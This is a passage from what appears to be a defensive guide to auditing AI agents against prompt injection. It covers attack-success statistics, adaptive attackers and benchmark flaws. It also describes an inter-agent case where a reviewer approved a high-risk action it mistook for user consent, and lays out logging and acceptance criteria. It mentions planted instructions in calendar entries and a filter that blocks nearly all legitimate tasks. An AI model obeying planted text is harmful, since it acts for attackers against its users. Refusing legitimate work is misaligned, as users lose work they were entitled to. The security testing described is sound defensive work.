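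Customers can't replace the model in a closed product such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. They can ask the vendor for results of this kind, or call the tools themselves with the agent's credentials if the product allows it. Otherwise they have only the paired test and attack counts.

### What a clean run of attacks proves

Some paths will still depend on the model, such as the one from customers' tickets to replies. For these, the auditor has to estimate an attack success rate. Suppose 300 independent attempts all fail. If the true success rate is p, the chance of that is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

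(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

For n = 300, the limit is about 1%. An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

| Success rate per attempt | Clean attempts needed to rule out a higher rate | Chance of a success in 100 attempts | Chance of a success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 63% | over 99.9% |
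| 0.1% | 3,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 1% | 9.5% |

These figures assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Real attackers learn from each failure, so their hundredth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than their first. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, and two of the three leading models tested leaked all their secrets within ten rounds. A check written in ordinary code let no secrets through during 15,000 attacks.

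The assumption that attempts are independent can also fail within the test. Three hundred rewordings of one trick are closer to one independent attempt than to 300. Some paths are also easier to attack than others. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, of 4.7% at one attempt and 63.0% at 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate at 100 would have been 99%. The most likely reason for the shortfall is that some targets gave way quickly while others resisted every attempt.

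An average success rate can therefore hide one very weak path. If an auditor spreads 300 attempts over 30 paths, each path gets ten, and if all ten fail, that rules out only success rates above about 26%. It makes more sense to concentrate attempts on the paths where a success would do the most harm, and to let the testers adapt.

An adaptive attack may also fail because the attack itself is weak. Narisetty and colleagues wrote an attack tailored to one defence, and it succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. They suspect that the gentler wording they used to get past the defence also made the agent less likely to follow the attack's instructions.

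### What to measure besides attacks

A system that refuses everything will pass any test that counts only attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) includes a filter with a low attack success rate that left an older model completing 1.7% of its legitimate tasks, down from 46.7%. The auditor should record at least four other things:

- **Legitimate tasks blocked.** Run a fixed list of real tasks with the checks on and then off. Tasks that fail only with the checks on are the cost of the boundary, and the rest are the model's own failures.
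- **Approvals per completed task.** Report this beside the attack results. In the browser comparison, the defence that checked only data moving between websites asked for 0.22 approvals per completed task, while Zverev and colleagues' system asked for 1.84. The defence with fewer prompts was also the one that let most attacks through. It is also worth counting how often the first prompt a person sees is for the attack itself, which was true in 39 of 45 attack runs in *Flowsh*.
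- **Content with unknown authors.** Count the share of items the assistant reads that have no recorded author, and check what the software does with them. Treating them as trusted undoes the boundary, while blocking them may stop a lot of work.
- **Labels lost between tools.** Plant an item by the clerk, follow it through every tool, saved file and agent, and count the steps where the clerk's name is missing.

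Labels can be lost when one agent passes instructions to another. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) examined OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where a main agent's instructions reach a second agent marked as a message from the user. The same model made opposite decisions about the same request depending on whether it was marked as coming from the user. An automatic reviewer recognised the action as high risk but allowed it because it mistook the main agent's words for the user's approval.

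### What benchmark scores leave out

The AgentDojo benchmark reports how many tasks an agent completes and how many attacks succeed. If no attacks succeed, the defence may not be the reason. When Narisetty and colleagues ran a small open model on a sample of AgentDojo's office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a defence, so those tasks couldn't show whether any defence worked. In one task, the agent read a planted instruction in a calendar entry, ignored it and answered the user's question.

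In other runs, such as Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's read-only ones, the agent took no consequential action. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports trials in which no attack succeeded, but the agent had often put off financial actions because the instructions were incomplete. An auditor should therefore count the runs in which the planted text reached the model and the agent attempted a consequential action before quoting a rate. *Flowsh* excludes attacks whose text never reached the model, which reduced 57 planned runs to 40 in one test.

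The scoring can make a defence look better or worse than it is. AgentDojo's strict check counts an attack as failed if the agent tries to send the attacker money but gets the account number wrong. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives an example in which the planted text replaces the bill the agent was supposed to pay, so the agent can't complete the task however good the defence is.

As Siu and colleagues point out, AgentDojo also doesn't include information for the model about who is authorised to do what, so its scores can't show whether Ben caused an action that only Ava is allowed to take. The scores are more useful for comparing how vulnerable different models are to known attacks.

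### Logs that lead back to an author

If a payment does go through wrongly, an investigator should be able to start from the payment and find everyone whose text could have influenced it. For each consequential action, the log needs:

- the exact action and its arguments, and the account that carried it out
- the person or event that started the run, and any agent that passed the task on
- every item the model had read by then, with its authors and a hash of the version it read
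- the rule that allowed the action, and the permissions in force at that moment
- the approver, if there was one, and what the approval screen showed

Items saved to memory need the same details. As Cai and colleagues point out, a later session that uses a saved note begins with an ordinary memory lookup, so the note must include its source and the identity of the earlier run.

The software should write these records itself, because planted text can influence an agent's account of why it acted. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the log. Wang and colleagues surveyed 71 works and found few reports of tamper-evident records and no benchmark that tests the whole chain from source to action. A company therefore has to run its own drill, in which somebody who didn't plan the test gets the log and a marker payment and tries to name the people whose text led to that payment.

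Complete logs contain a lot of private material. Storing references and hashes instead of full text reduces the exposure, but this works only if the company keeps the original versions for as long as it keeps the log.

### Changes that require a retest

A test result applies only to the system as it was that day.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New connector | Check the labels on its content, then run the paired test from it to each action |
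| New tool | Run the full-control test on that tool from every source |
| New agent | Follow a labelled item through each handover, and repeat the full-control test on all the tools the agent can reach |
| New sharing setting or group member | Redraw the affected paths, and run the paired test with an account from the changed group |
| New model | Repeat the attack counts and the legitimate tasks |

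A new model doesn't invalidate the full-control test, because that test didn't depend on how the old model behaved. If a vendor also changes the surrounding software, the company should repeat all the tests.

### Acceptance criteria

None of the released systems described earlier checks every author's permissions, but a company can still meet these criteria by removing tools or splitting agents. An assistant with no way to make payments passes the full-control test for payments. The work is done when all of the following are true:

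1. The map covers every agent the company could find. Each amplifying path is either closed or has a named owner who has accepted it in writing, with a limit on the possible loss.
2. In the full-control test, no unauthorised marker action succeeds on any closed path, and the same attempts do succeed with the check switched off. If the company can't run this test on a product, it counts that product's paths as open.
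3. In the paired test, the authorised request works, the unauthorised one fails, and the log identifies the rule that stopped it. Where the company has removed the action altogether, both should fail.
4. No content with an unknown author can lead to a consequential action without approval from someone who may perform that action.
5. The system completes an agreed share of legitimate tasks, such as 95% of those it completed with the checks off, and stays within an agreed number of approvals per day.
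6. For each open path that relies on a model or a filter, the owner has seen the number of attempts, the upper limit on the success rate, and whether the testers could adapt.
7. Summaries that executives use for decisions show who wrote the material behind each main point, and somebody has measured how far one author's wording can change them.
8. An investigator can name the authors behind ten marker actions, chosen at random, from the logs alone.
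9. Somebody is responsible for each kind of retest and has the authority to switch the agent off until it passes.
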